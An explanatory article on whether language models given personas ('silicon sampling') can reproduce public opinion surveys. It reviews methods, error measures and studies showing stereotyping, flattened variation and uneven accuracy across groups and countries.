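# Can language models simulate public opinion on contested moral and political questions?

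## What does it mean to simulate public opinion?

Public opinion is the mix of views that a population holds on a question. Pollsters normally measure it by surveying a sample of people. In the last few years, researchers and companies have instead tried surveying a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. They give the model descriptions of many different people, ask it to answer survey questions as each person, and treat the answers as a sample of the public. Researchers call this method silicon sampling, and they call each description a persona.

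Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna already market synthetic respondents to supplement or replace human ones, as Cummins notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). Other pollsters avoid them. Courtney Kennedy, who heads methods at the Pew Research Center in the United States, says in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that Pew interviews only real people. She adds that studies of synthetic respondents, including some by Pew, have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

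### How a survey estimates opinion

A good survey starts with a random sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew, for example, mails letters to home addresses drawn at random from a list covering the whole United States. Because selection is random, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance alone. For a percentage near 50 in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is about 98/√n percentage points, which is about 3 points for 1,000 people and 14 for 50. A national poll of 500 can therefore describe the country but generally includes too few Black or Hispanic adults to report their views separately, as Keeter notes in *Polling course overview*.

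Many of the people selected for a poll never answer, and those who do differ from those who don't. Pollsters correct for this by weighting. If graduates make up half the sample but a third of the population, each graduate's answer counts as two thirds of an answer and everyone else's as one and a third. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members invited to a February 2026 survey responded, giving a margin of error of 1.6 points. But the response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it.

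The margin of error covers only random sampling error. It leaves out nonresponse errors that weighting fails to fix and the effect of question wording. Keeter gives an example from 1994, when 55% of Americans agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, but only 36% chose that view in another poll that set it against good diplomacy. Even election polls, which pollsters can check against a vote count, miss by a little under 2 points on average for each party or candidate. The survey figures that researchers use to judge a simulation are therefore estimates too, and a simulation within two or three points of a survey may be as close as a second survey would have been.

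### How silicon sampling imitates it

The researcher first builds the personas, either from census tables or by turning the records of real survey respondents into short descriptions. Each persona then goes to the model together with the question. An invented example:

> You are a 58-year-old woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a shop, go to church most weeks and usually vote Republican. Should the law allow doctors to help terminally ill adults end their lives? Answer with one of these only: favour, oppose, not sure.

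The researcher records each persona's answer, then weights and totals the answers as a pollster would. Model outputs are partly random, so many researchers run each persona several times.

In symbols, the estimated share of the population giving an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | persona) × P(persona),

summed over all the personas. The census or survey supplies the second factor, how common each kind of person is. The model supplies only the first, how likely that kind of person is to give the answer. This division of labour deals with an obvious objection, that the people who write on the internet are a skewed selection of the public, because the researcher fixes the mix of personas from outside. It does nothing about a model that has the wrong idea of what a given kind of person thinks.

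Simulating more respondents doesn't help with that either. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) built personas from 14 attributes of each of the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. They ran each persona 30 times through OpenAI's GPT-5.4, producing 60,360 simulated respondents for roughly $300 to $600, depending on the method. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error under half a percentage point. Yet on average the simulated means differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers scatter around their mean). Most of that gap is not due to sample size, so a margin of error reported with a simulated percentage would be close to meaningless.

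Most researchers ask the model one question at a time and clear its memory in between, as in 66 of the 75 preprints that Lam and colleagues reviewed. When Lam and colleagues put the whole questionnaire in one prompt, it was cheaper and did no worse. Nearly all studies offer fixed answer options. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) checked 53 simulation studies and found only 11 with any free-text component. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has models reply in free text, as in an interview, and uses a second model to sort the replies into the survey's categories.

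A more radical variant drops the personas and asks the model directly what percentage of a group would choose each option. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested both approaches with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups of Americans, comparing the results with a real survey of about 60,000 adults. The direct request came closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. It also costs far less, but it produces only percentages, not individual responses, so researchers can't examine how answers to different questions are related.

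### The origin: *Out of One, Many*

The method and its name come from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model has many biases, one for each kind of person whose writing it was trained on, whereas critics had usually spoken of a single bias. They also argued that describing a kind of person to the model can bring out the matching bias. They were looking for what they called algorithmic fidelity, or how closely the relations between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups.

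Their main test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent, they wrote a first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other attributes. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom that person had voted for, and recorded the probability it gave each candidate's name. The Republican's average shares of the vote between the two main candidates were as follows.

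| Election | GPT-3 personas | Real respondents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 |

Simulated votes also closely matched individuals' reported votes, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 on a measure suited to yes-or-no data. In a further study, the model received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and produced an answer to the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from that in the human data by only 0.026 on average.

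These results are striking for a 2020 model, especially since its training text ended before the 2020 election. But the vote test was easy because the backstories included party and ideology, which together are almost enough to predict an American's presidential vote. The match was poor among pure independents, whose votes can't be predicted from party. A gap of 6 points is also large for election polling.

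Later tests were less favourable. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could match average opinions, but its answers varied far too little. Cummins re-ran the twelfth-question study in 66 defensible configurations, and the correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a real survey asks the question about assisted dying from the sample prompt above, and a simulation produces the second column of figures.

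| Answer | Real | Simulated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 52% | 70% | 18 |
| Oppose | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Not sure | 8% | 0% | 8 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap, ignoring sign: (18 + 10 + 8) / 3 = 12 percentage points. The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps, (18 + 10 + 8) / 2 = 18 points, usually written 0.18. This means that 18 in every 100 simulated respondents would have to switch answers for the two columns to agree. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) notes that the combined share of any set of categories can be off by at most this distance.

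Mean absolute error depends on how many answer options a question has, which matters when comparing studies. Adding four options that nobody picks in either column would lower the mean absolute error from 12 points to about 5, while the total variation distance would stay at 0.18. A low mean error on a question with many options may therefore be less impressive than it looks. Neither measure shows which answers the simulation got wrong. Here it has left out every undecided person, and a researcher would need to look at the rows to notice. On rating scales, total variation distance also treats a shift from 1 to 2 as just as bad as a shift from 1 to 10. Gong and colleagues use a measure that also counts how far along the scale the answers have to move.

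Some users, such as a campaign that wants to know only which side is ahead, would call the simulation a success because both columns show a majority in favour.

### What a correct total can hide

The overall percentage, which pollsters call the topline, is only one of the levels at which a simulation can succeed or fail. Suppose a population is split equally between two groups, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second favour a policy, so the total is 50%. A simulation that puts them at 90% and 10% also totals 50%. Its topline error is zero, but its error within each group is 30 points, and it shows a gap of 80 points between the groups instead of 20. Anyone planning a campaign or a compromise from these figures would badly overestimate how divided the groups are.

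Subgroup estimates can be right while the individuals are wrong, if the simulation finds the right number of supporters in a group but picks the wrong people. Lam and colleagues' simulated Singaporeans gave the same answer as the person they copied only about 40% of the time. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries. The simulated answers correlated with those of the matched person at 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. The right comparison for these figures is 0.44, the correlation between the real answers and the best statistical guess from the same attributes. That benchmark is well below 1 because people with the same profile disagree with each other. Errors about individuals may cancel out in a topline, but they defeat the purpose of a digital twin, a persona that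 is supposed to stand in for one particular person.

Simulations tend to do worst at reproducing how much answers differ from person to person. In the Singapore study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average less than a quarter of that of the real ones. When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is to claim government benefits fraudulently, real respondents averaged 2.5 and varied considerably, while every simulated respondent answered 1. Suchecki and Florès traced much of the problem to the persona. In their data, a person's profile accounted for about a fifth of the variation in real answers, and the models' answers depended on the profile 2.4 to 3.2 times as heavily.

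If 60% of a group favour a policy, the best guess about any one member is "favour", and a model that always gives that answer will be right 60% of the time. A model that answers "favour" at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's overall split, but matches individual members only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Predicting individuals as accurately as possible therefore conflicts with reproducing the spread of opinion. This may partly explain why Cummins, in a separate test of 252 configurations, found that those that did well on one criterion often did poorly on another.

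Simulating public opinion can also mean reproducing the relations between answers, such as whether people who worry about crime also want less immigration, and how strongly the two are linked. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, show that the usual checks can completely miss errors in these relations. They drew each answer separately from the real percentages for that question. This gets every overall percentage right but ignores how real people's answers go together. They then measured how far real people were from their nearest simulated counterpart, on a scale where 1 is as close as another human sample would be. On the World Values Survey, this method scored 1.16, and six language models did worse, scoring between 1.20 and 1.28. Such errors can seriously mislead researchers who want to explain opinion. According to *Large Language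 Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), nearly half of the statistical relationships that Bisbee and colleagues estimated from simulated data differed significantly from the human ones, and in about a third of those cases the sign was reversed.

Finally, simulating public opinion can mean simulating how it changes over time. A simulation might reproduce this year's opinion but miss next year's shift, or exaggerate how far an argument or event would move people. Stability is also hard to imitate, because people often answer the same question differently when a pollster asks it again. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts it as an error when a model repeats its answers more consistently than people do. The paper, whose authors all work for a company that shares the benchmark's name, stresses that good performance on one kind of test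 does not establish good performance on the others.

All of these levels concern the answers people give to pollsters, sometimes about matters they have hardly thought about. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies instead try to bring out considered judgments, the views people hold after balanced information and discussion. A model could simulate one kind of opinion accurately but not the other.

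## Do the overall percentages match those of real surveys?

Overall percentages should be easier to get right than the answers of individuals or groups, because errors about individuals and groups can cancel out. In American tests, the best simulated percentages come within about 2 points of real surveys on presidential approval and party vote, which pollsters ask about very often and which people mostly answer along party lines. On most other questions the average gap is at least 4 points per answer option, and on some it is more than 10.

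The Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* on 30 September 2026 (Smith, 2026). Smith and five Pew colleagues tested whether digital twins they had built from profile information could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to portray some answers as nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026). This tendency alone can make the overall percentages badly wrong. If 60% of every group holds the same view and each persona gives its group's most likely answer, the total becomes 100%.

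The most detailed figures come from Verasight, a US company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. Pew, which interviews only real people, isn't neutral either. But Verasight seriously tried to make digital twins work in its June 2026 test, and it has published the prompt and question wording.

### Tests with simple personas

For Verasight's first test, reported in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2025) turned the demographic traits and party of 1,500 Verasight survey respondents into a paragraph about each person, then had language models answer three questions as that person. Two were standard in American polling: whether the person approves of Donald Trump's performance as president, and which party's candidate they would vote for in a congressional election (the "generic ballot"). The third question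 was new and offered a choice between limiting local zoning rules so that more homes can be built and leaving the rules unchanged.

In FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models' errors on the two standard questions ranged from 4 to 23 points. Even the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, missed Trump's approval by about 4 points and overstated disapproval of him. It also almost never answered "don't know", whereas about 3% of real people did.

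On zoning, GPT-4o-mini put the less popular side ahead. It also overstated support for both sides, because it again produced almost no "don't know" answers and gave undecided respondents a position instead.

The approval figure also included errors in both directions that partly cancelled out. GPT-4o-mini labelled about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving. Since its total still overstated disapproval, it must have wrongly labelled an even larger number of people as disapproving.

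Verasight then gave the model records of whether each person had voted and their opinion of Trump's tariffs, told it to reason step by step, and switched to a newer model, GPT-5. With all these changes, the estimate for the generic ballot became more accurate, but the estimate for Trump approval became less accurate, and the results for a question on immigration were still far off.

Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* tested GPT-5.2 more broadly, using 2,000 respondents and 52 questions on health care, society, education, technology, life and politics. The mean absolute error across the 305 answer options was 14.5 points. This error is larger than it may seem, because with nearly six options per question on average, it implies a total variation distance of about 0.43. Results were worse on non-political questions than on political ones. Verasight left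 questions that allowed several answers out of the main analysis because the results were so poor. On those questions, the model systematically omitted some options that real people chose.

### The strongest version Verasight could build

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to give the method its best chance. Their system, THESEUS, starts with the census records of 1,000 adult citizens, which supply each persona's age, sex, race, education, income and location. Census records contain no political opinions, so the researchers used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 real Verasight interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news source.

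GPT-5.4 then reads the persona and gives a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. For Trump approval, it might return 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know. Finally, the researchers weight the personas to match the census on demographics and Verasight's interviews on politics, then add up the probabilities.

In an optional variant, the model also researches the topic and estimates the national percentages directly. The researchers then nudge every persona towards that estimate by adding the same constant c to the log-odds of an answer:

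log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + c

Here p is the persona's original probability and p′ the adjusted one. The researchers choose c so that the new total falls halfway between the personas' total and the direct estimate. With c = 0.5, for example, a persona with a 50% chance of approving moves to 62%, while one at 95% moves only to 97%. The adjustment helped most on difficult questions about recent events, but it makes the result partly a forecast of the total rather than purely a simulated poll.

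THESEUS had an average error of 6.6 points. The table gives the results for 12 of the 16 questions. The last column is the total variation distance, calculated from the other two columns (gap × options / 2).

| Question | Answer options | Average gap per option, in points | Simulated respondents in 100 who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |
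| Willingness to vote for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| Choice between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
| Higher taxes on companies and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack on the US Capitol | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
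| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of taxes | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Generic ballot | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

The last two results are impressive, but they depend heavily on real interviews. According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to these two questions. THESEUS gets its mix of parties and past votes from real people, so the language model mainly has to predict that a Republican who voted for Trump probably approves of Trump. A conventional statistical model fitted to the same interviews might do that equally well. Conducting 15,000 interviews on Verasight's panel would also cost about $65,000 to $70,000, although a pollster could reuse them for many questions.

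The test was also easier than a comparison with an independent survey. GPT-5.4 never saw the real answers to the 16 questions, but those answers and the personas' politics came from the same pool of interviews. If Verasight's respondents had unusual politics, that would affect both the real and the simulated percentages.

The researchers dealt with the missing "don't know" answers by writing expected ranges into the prompt, such as 2–5% for presidential approval and 18–35% for policy questions that few people have thought about. Any improvement from this reflects what pollsters already know, so it doesn't show that the model can identify which questions leave people undecided.

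Having the model reason through each persona before answering reduced the average error the most, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made almost no difference, nor did raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000. Adding current news to the prompt made most results worse, because the model treated the news summary's description of the country as an instruction for how each persona should answer.

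### Errors that cancel out

THESEUS was much less accurate within the parties than overall. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It pulled both parties' answers towards an even split, so its simulated Democrats were too conservative and its simulated Republicans too liberal. These two errors largely offset each other in a national total.

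This looks like the opposite of Pew's finding that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Part of the conflict may come from whether the model is asked for a single answer or for percentages. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer as one member of a group at a time, it often gave the same answer in all 20 runs. When they asked it for the group's percentages instead, its answers were slightly more spread out than those of real people, especially for liberals. THESEUS also asks for probabilities, so a similar tendency could make its simulated partisans less distinct. Its statistical step may add to this because it predicts party and past vote with separate models, which could produce too many Democrats who voted for Trump.

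*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average.

In Morris's first test, too, GPT-4o-mini's national figure for disapproval of Trump was only about 4 points off, but, as Futurism reported, the model overstated disapproval among Black respondents by 15 points.

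### Which issues come out best?

Gong and colleagues compared a wider range of political issues, using 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study on topics including abortion, guns, policing, immigration, health care, federal spending and the war in Ukraine. They formed their 20 groups by combining five ideologies, from very liberal to very conservative, with two genders and two racial categories.

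Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest total movement of respondents along the answer scale that would turn the simulated distribution into the real one. Moving 10% of respondents one step counts the same as moving 5% two steps. They also compared average opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked the model directly for a group's percentages, the resulting average opinion was off by 0.147, equivalent to about 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Using personas increased the error by 0.10. These errors are for groups such as very conservative white women, so national totals could be more accurate.

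Errors seem to have been smaller than average for questions about abortion and attitudes to race and gender, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers converted the text of each question into 100 numbers that represent its meaning, then looked for numbers associated with small errors. The number most strongly linked to small errors also tended to be high for abortion questions, but the correlation was only 0.43. The researchers didn't rank the topics or identify a worst one.

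The differences by ideology were clearer. The error in average opinion was 0.065 larger for very conservative groups than for moderates, but only 0.013 larger for very liberal ones. This fits Pew's finding about Republicans. Race made little difference, but the study put all non-white Americans into one category, so it couldn't have detected a problem specific to Black adults. Some of the survey's results may have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, which runs to October 2023, seven months after the survey came out.

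These tests suggest that models do best on partisan questions that pollsters ask often. But THESEUS missed badly on deportation, even though it is one of the most prominent issues in American politics. The question was about deporting all undocumented immigrants, regardless of how long they have lived in the country or whether they have committed other crimes. Party may predict views on such a sweeping proposal less well than it predicts approval of a president.

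Trump approval is easier to simulate because party nearly determines people's answers and because the model's training data includes thousands of published results. It's hard to say which matters more. To separate the two, researchers would need questions that are new but strongly partisan, and others that are often polled but not partisan.

### How do these errors compare with those of ordinary polls?

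Even a perfect poll of 1,000 people wouldn't exactly match a larger survey. To measure the expected gap, Morris and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from their real interviews and averaged the differences between these samples and the full results. THESEUS's error was close to this "sampling floor" on Trump approval and the generic ballot.

The errors in the table are averages, so they should be compared with the average error of a random sample, not with the familiar 3-point margin of error, which 95% of samples stay within. For a simple random sample of 1,000, the average error is about 1.3 points on a percentage near 50, and smaller for rare answers such as "don't know". THESEUS's errors of about 2 points are therefore somewhat larger than sampling error alone, but small enough that its results could be mistaken for another pollster's. On the Venezuela question, its error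 was about ten times the average for a random sample.

Many cheap polls, however, replace random samples with online opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, often for small rewards. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* reports an average error of 5 to 6 points for these panels and 3.3 points for the company's own digital twins, measured against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen. StatSocial sells the twins, so these are a vendor's claims. If its figure for opt-in panels is about right, THESEUS's average error of 6.6 points is only slightly worse than that of polls that many clients already buy.

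But such averages depend heavily on the choice of questions and the number of answer options, and they also depend on the benchmark. Researchers can check some poll answers against official records, as Pew Research Center (2023) did with Trump's 47% share of the 2020 vote. Opinions on zoning have no official record, so the only benchmark is another survey. If that survey is already public, a model may have learned its results in training.

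Opt-in polls also contain errors from bogus respondents, who click through without answering sincerely. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested several ways of removing them. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to voter records didn't reduce the error. Interviewing more people of the same kind wouldn't fix this, just as adding personas doesn't fix a model's errors. Unlike a model, though, an opt-in poll can put a new question to at least some people who answer it honestly.

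The case for simulation is therefore strongest when a user needs a rough figure quickly, the question is familiar and the alternative is a poor poll. Simulation compares less well with good polls. In 14 Senate races in 2026, simulated surveys missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Simulation works best on presidential approval, but recent polls on that question are already available for free.

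Gong and colleagues tried to predict the size of the error from only the group and the wording of the question, so that researchers could know in advance which simulated figures to trust. For direct requests, their formula explained about 53% of the variation in the earth mover's distance on questions it hadn't seen, but only 27% of the variation in the error in average opinion. For personas, it did worse than assuming the same error every time. They suggest relying more on the model where the formula predicts a small error, and interviewing people where it doesn't.

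## Are real groups and countries represented?

Even when the prompt gives no persona, a model's answers resemble some people's views more than others'. This matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for its opinion. Silicon sampling depends instead on what researchers call steerability, which is whether the answers change in the right way when the prompt describes a particular kind of person. A model could imitate every group well despite having very skewed default views, or be unable to imitate anyone even though its default answers match the national average.

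Newer models are easier to steer than older ones, at least towards the views of a named country. They still represent the views of some groups and countries much better than others, and they tend to understate how much opinions vary within a group.

### Default views

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, ran an early large test of models' default and steered views. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew surveys. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, and compared these probabilities with how the American public and 60 groups within it had answered.

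Their score for a question with N answer options is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0.7 means that respondents would have to move, on average, 30% of the length of the answer scale. When the model has no persona, the average score over all questions is its "representativeness".

All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ from each other on climate change.

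Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text generator into an assistant, seemed to make models less representative. OpenAI's davinci, which lacked this training, scored almost the same for very conservative Americans (0.772) as for liberal ones (0.774). The instruction-tuned text-davinci-003 was further from both groups, especially very conservative Americans (0.661, compared with 0.721 for liberals). OpenAI's tuned models were also closer to well-educated people with high incomes, whereas the untuned ones were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes.

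All nine models matched the opinions of some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. The poor match for people over 65 may be because few of them rated the models' answers. OpenAI reported that almost none of the workers who rated answers for one of its earlier models were over 65, but it hasn't said who rated answers for its commercial models, so this is a guess.

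Text-davinci-003 scored low partly because it typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. For example, it gave a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden. The slant also varied by topic. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion, so a researcher can't correct for the slant by shifting every answer the same distance to the right.

### Answering as a member of a group

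Santurkar and colleagues tested whether models could be steered toward the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group to the model through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted whichever version worked best, which overstates how well the models would do for a pollster, who wouldn't know in advance which version to use. Even so, the gains were modest and about the same size for most groups, so the groups that the models represented worst without steering were still represented worst with it.

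Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested newer models on 100 contentious OpinionQA questions. When they told GPT-4.1 to answer as a typical Democrat, Republican, man, woman, Black American or White American, the average total variation distance from the group's real answers was about 0.55. This means more than half of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real group's. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did only slightly better, at 0.52. The questions were hard, and asking for a "typical" member encourages a model to give the most common answer.

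As in the test by Gong and colleagues, the models did much better when asked to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The distance then averaged 0.29 across six models and three sets of questions, one of them about books. But on 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose when answering as a member of the group. Accurate percentages are therefore no evidence that the model will answer accurately as a member of the group.

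Simulated results for subgroups may also be inconsistent with those for the whole population. In a real survey, if 60% of women and 50% of men favour a policy and the two groups are equally large, 55% of everyone favours it. If a researcher asks a model to answer as a woman, as a man and as an American, the three results need not be consistent. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which used the 2020 American National Election Studies, reports that simulated results often conflict in this way, so the total can depend on how finely the researcher divides the population. The models also consistently overestimated the share of a group that held its most common opinion.

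### Outsiders' views of a group

People rarely state their race or mention that they are partially sighted when they comment on immigration, so text that names an identity may just as well come from someone outside the group. A model prompted to "answer as a Black woman" could therefore repeat what other people write about Black women. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call this misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, and tested for it with 3,200 participants covering 16 American identities.

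Wang and colleagues tested whether language models' answers were closer to those of a group's real members or to those of people imitating them. Some participants answered questions in their own words as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including the 2023 version of GPT-4, then answered 100 times as a member of each group. The researchers compared the answers using six measures of similarity.

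On the question of what it is like to be a person of a given identity in America today, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 of these for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions, which are more like what pollsters ask, gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for white people. When GPT-4 answered about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it based its opinion on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

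The effect did not appear when participants and models judged whether a message was offensive, a task on which the persona made little difference.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. They call this flattening. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so 100 answers tend to be versions of the same common one. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three points of the researchers' five-point classification scale. When the models answered as non-binary people, their answers were often about others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants also wrote about disputes over who counts as non-binary, and one used two sets of pronouns.

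The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Names.** They replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because names often appear beside text that the person wrote. This usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but did less for white personas. It can't help with identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as blindness.
- **Temperature.** They raised this setting, which makes a model's output more random. GPT-4 was producing nonsense by 1.4, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.
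- **Other kinds of persona.** They described people by personality type, political leaning, invented life story or star sign. Some of these produced at least as wide a range of answers as race, gender or age.

The last method might be useful to a company looking for unexpected reactions to a product, but variety that comes from star signs doesn't show how many real people hold each view.

These were 2023 models, but Wang and colleagues expected the problems to last as long as developers train models to predict online text. Later evidence partly supports them. Kumagae and Kaneko compared real and simulated people with the same demographic traits, using 100 questions from each of two American surveys. The respondents simulated by Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clustered around typical profiles, another case of flattening. On the election survey, by contrast, some of GPT-5.4-nano's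 respondents were unusually far from any real person. Adjusting the simulated percentages to match the real ones, question by question, reduced these errors but didn't remove them.

### Rare combinations

Simulation would be most useful for studying groups too small for most polls to report, if models could supply those groups' views.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft paper by Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), tested this idea with 30 policy questions and more than 17,000 respondents from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. It found that the models relied heavily on the respondent's party and much less on other traits. The median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats in every model tested. It was 33 points against 20 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 19 against 11 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. This agrees with Pew's finding that its digital twins did especially badly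 on Republicans.

For smaller groups, they report results from GPT-3.5-Turbo only.

| Group | Real respondents | Average error, in points | Questions with the majority on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

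The model was no better than chance at picking the majority side for Black Republicans, even though its average error was slightly smaller for them than for white Republicans. This may be because the model treated both groups simply as Republicans, while real Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often puts the majority on the wrong side. The real figures are also uncertain, since a sample of 121 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The table suggests that rare combinations of traits are harder to simulate, but the evidence is too weak to support the paper's flat "no" on whether models can handle them.

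Shor and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 random orders. On a question about abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, simulated support ranged from 21% to 41%. The gap between the lowest and highest result was at least 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions, and about 6 points even on the most stable one. Most reorderings made a smaller difference, since the standard deviation was between 1 and 4 points. But a researcher who uses only one order can't tell how much the result depends on it.

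These problems weaken the case for using models to reach people whom surveys miss. Groups that pollsters struggle to reach may also write less of the text that models learn from, and outsiders may write much of the text about them. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet. When a model has little information about a group, its answers can reflect party or stereotype instead, and they will look just as confident. A pollster can compare a simulated national total with other polls, but there may be no comparable data for a group that few surveys reach. To check whether simulated answers from Black Republicans are accurate, for example, a pollster would still have to interview enough real Black Republicans.

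### Countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested a model from Anthropic, their employer. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of the people who had rated its answers were North Americans.

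When the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers generally became more similar to that country's than to any other's, but some overshot badly. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered as a Russian. The explanation it generated was that Russians tend to be conservative about sex and family. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

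Before *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had repeated the comparison with newer models and 66 countries and regions in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They asked the models directly for percentages, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey and the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was not especially close to China. It scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. For most countries, its default answers were a worse match than the average of human answers across all the countries.

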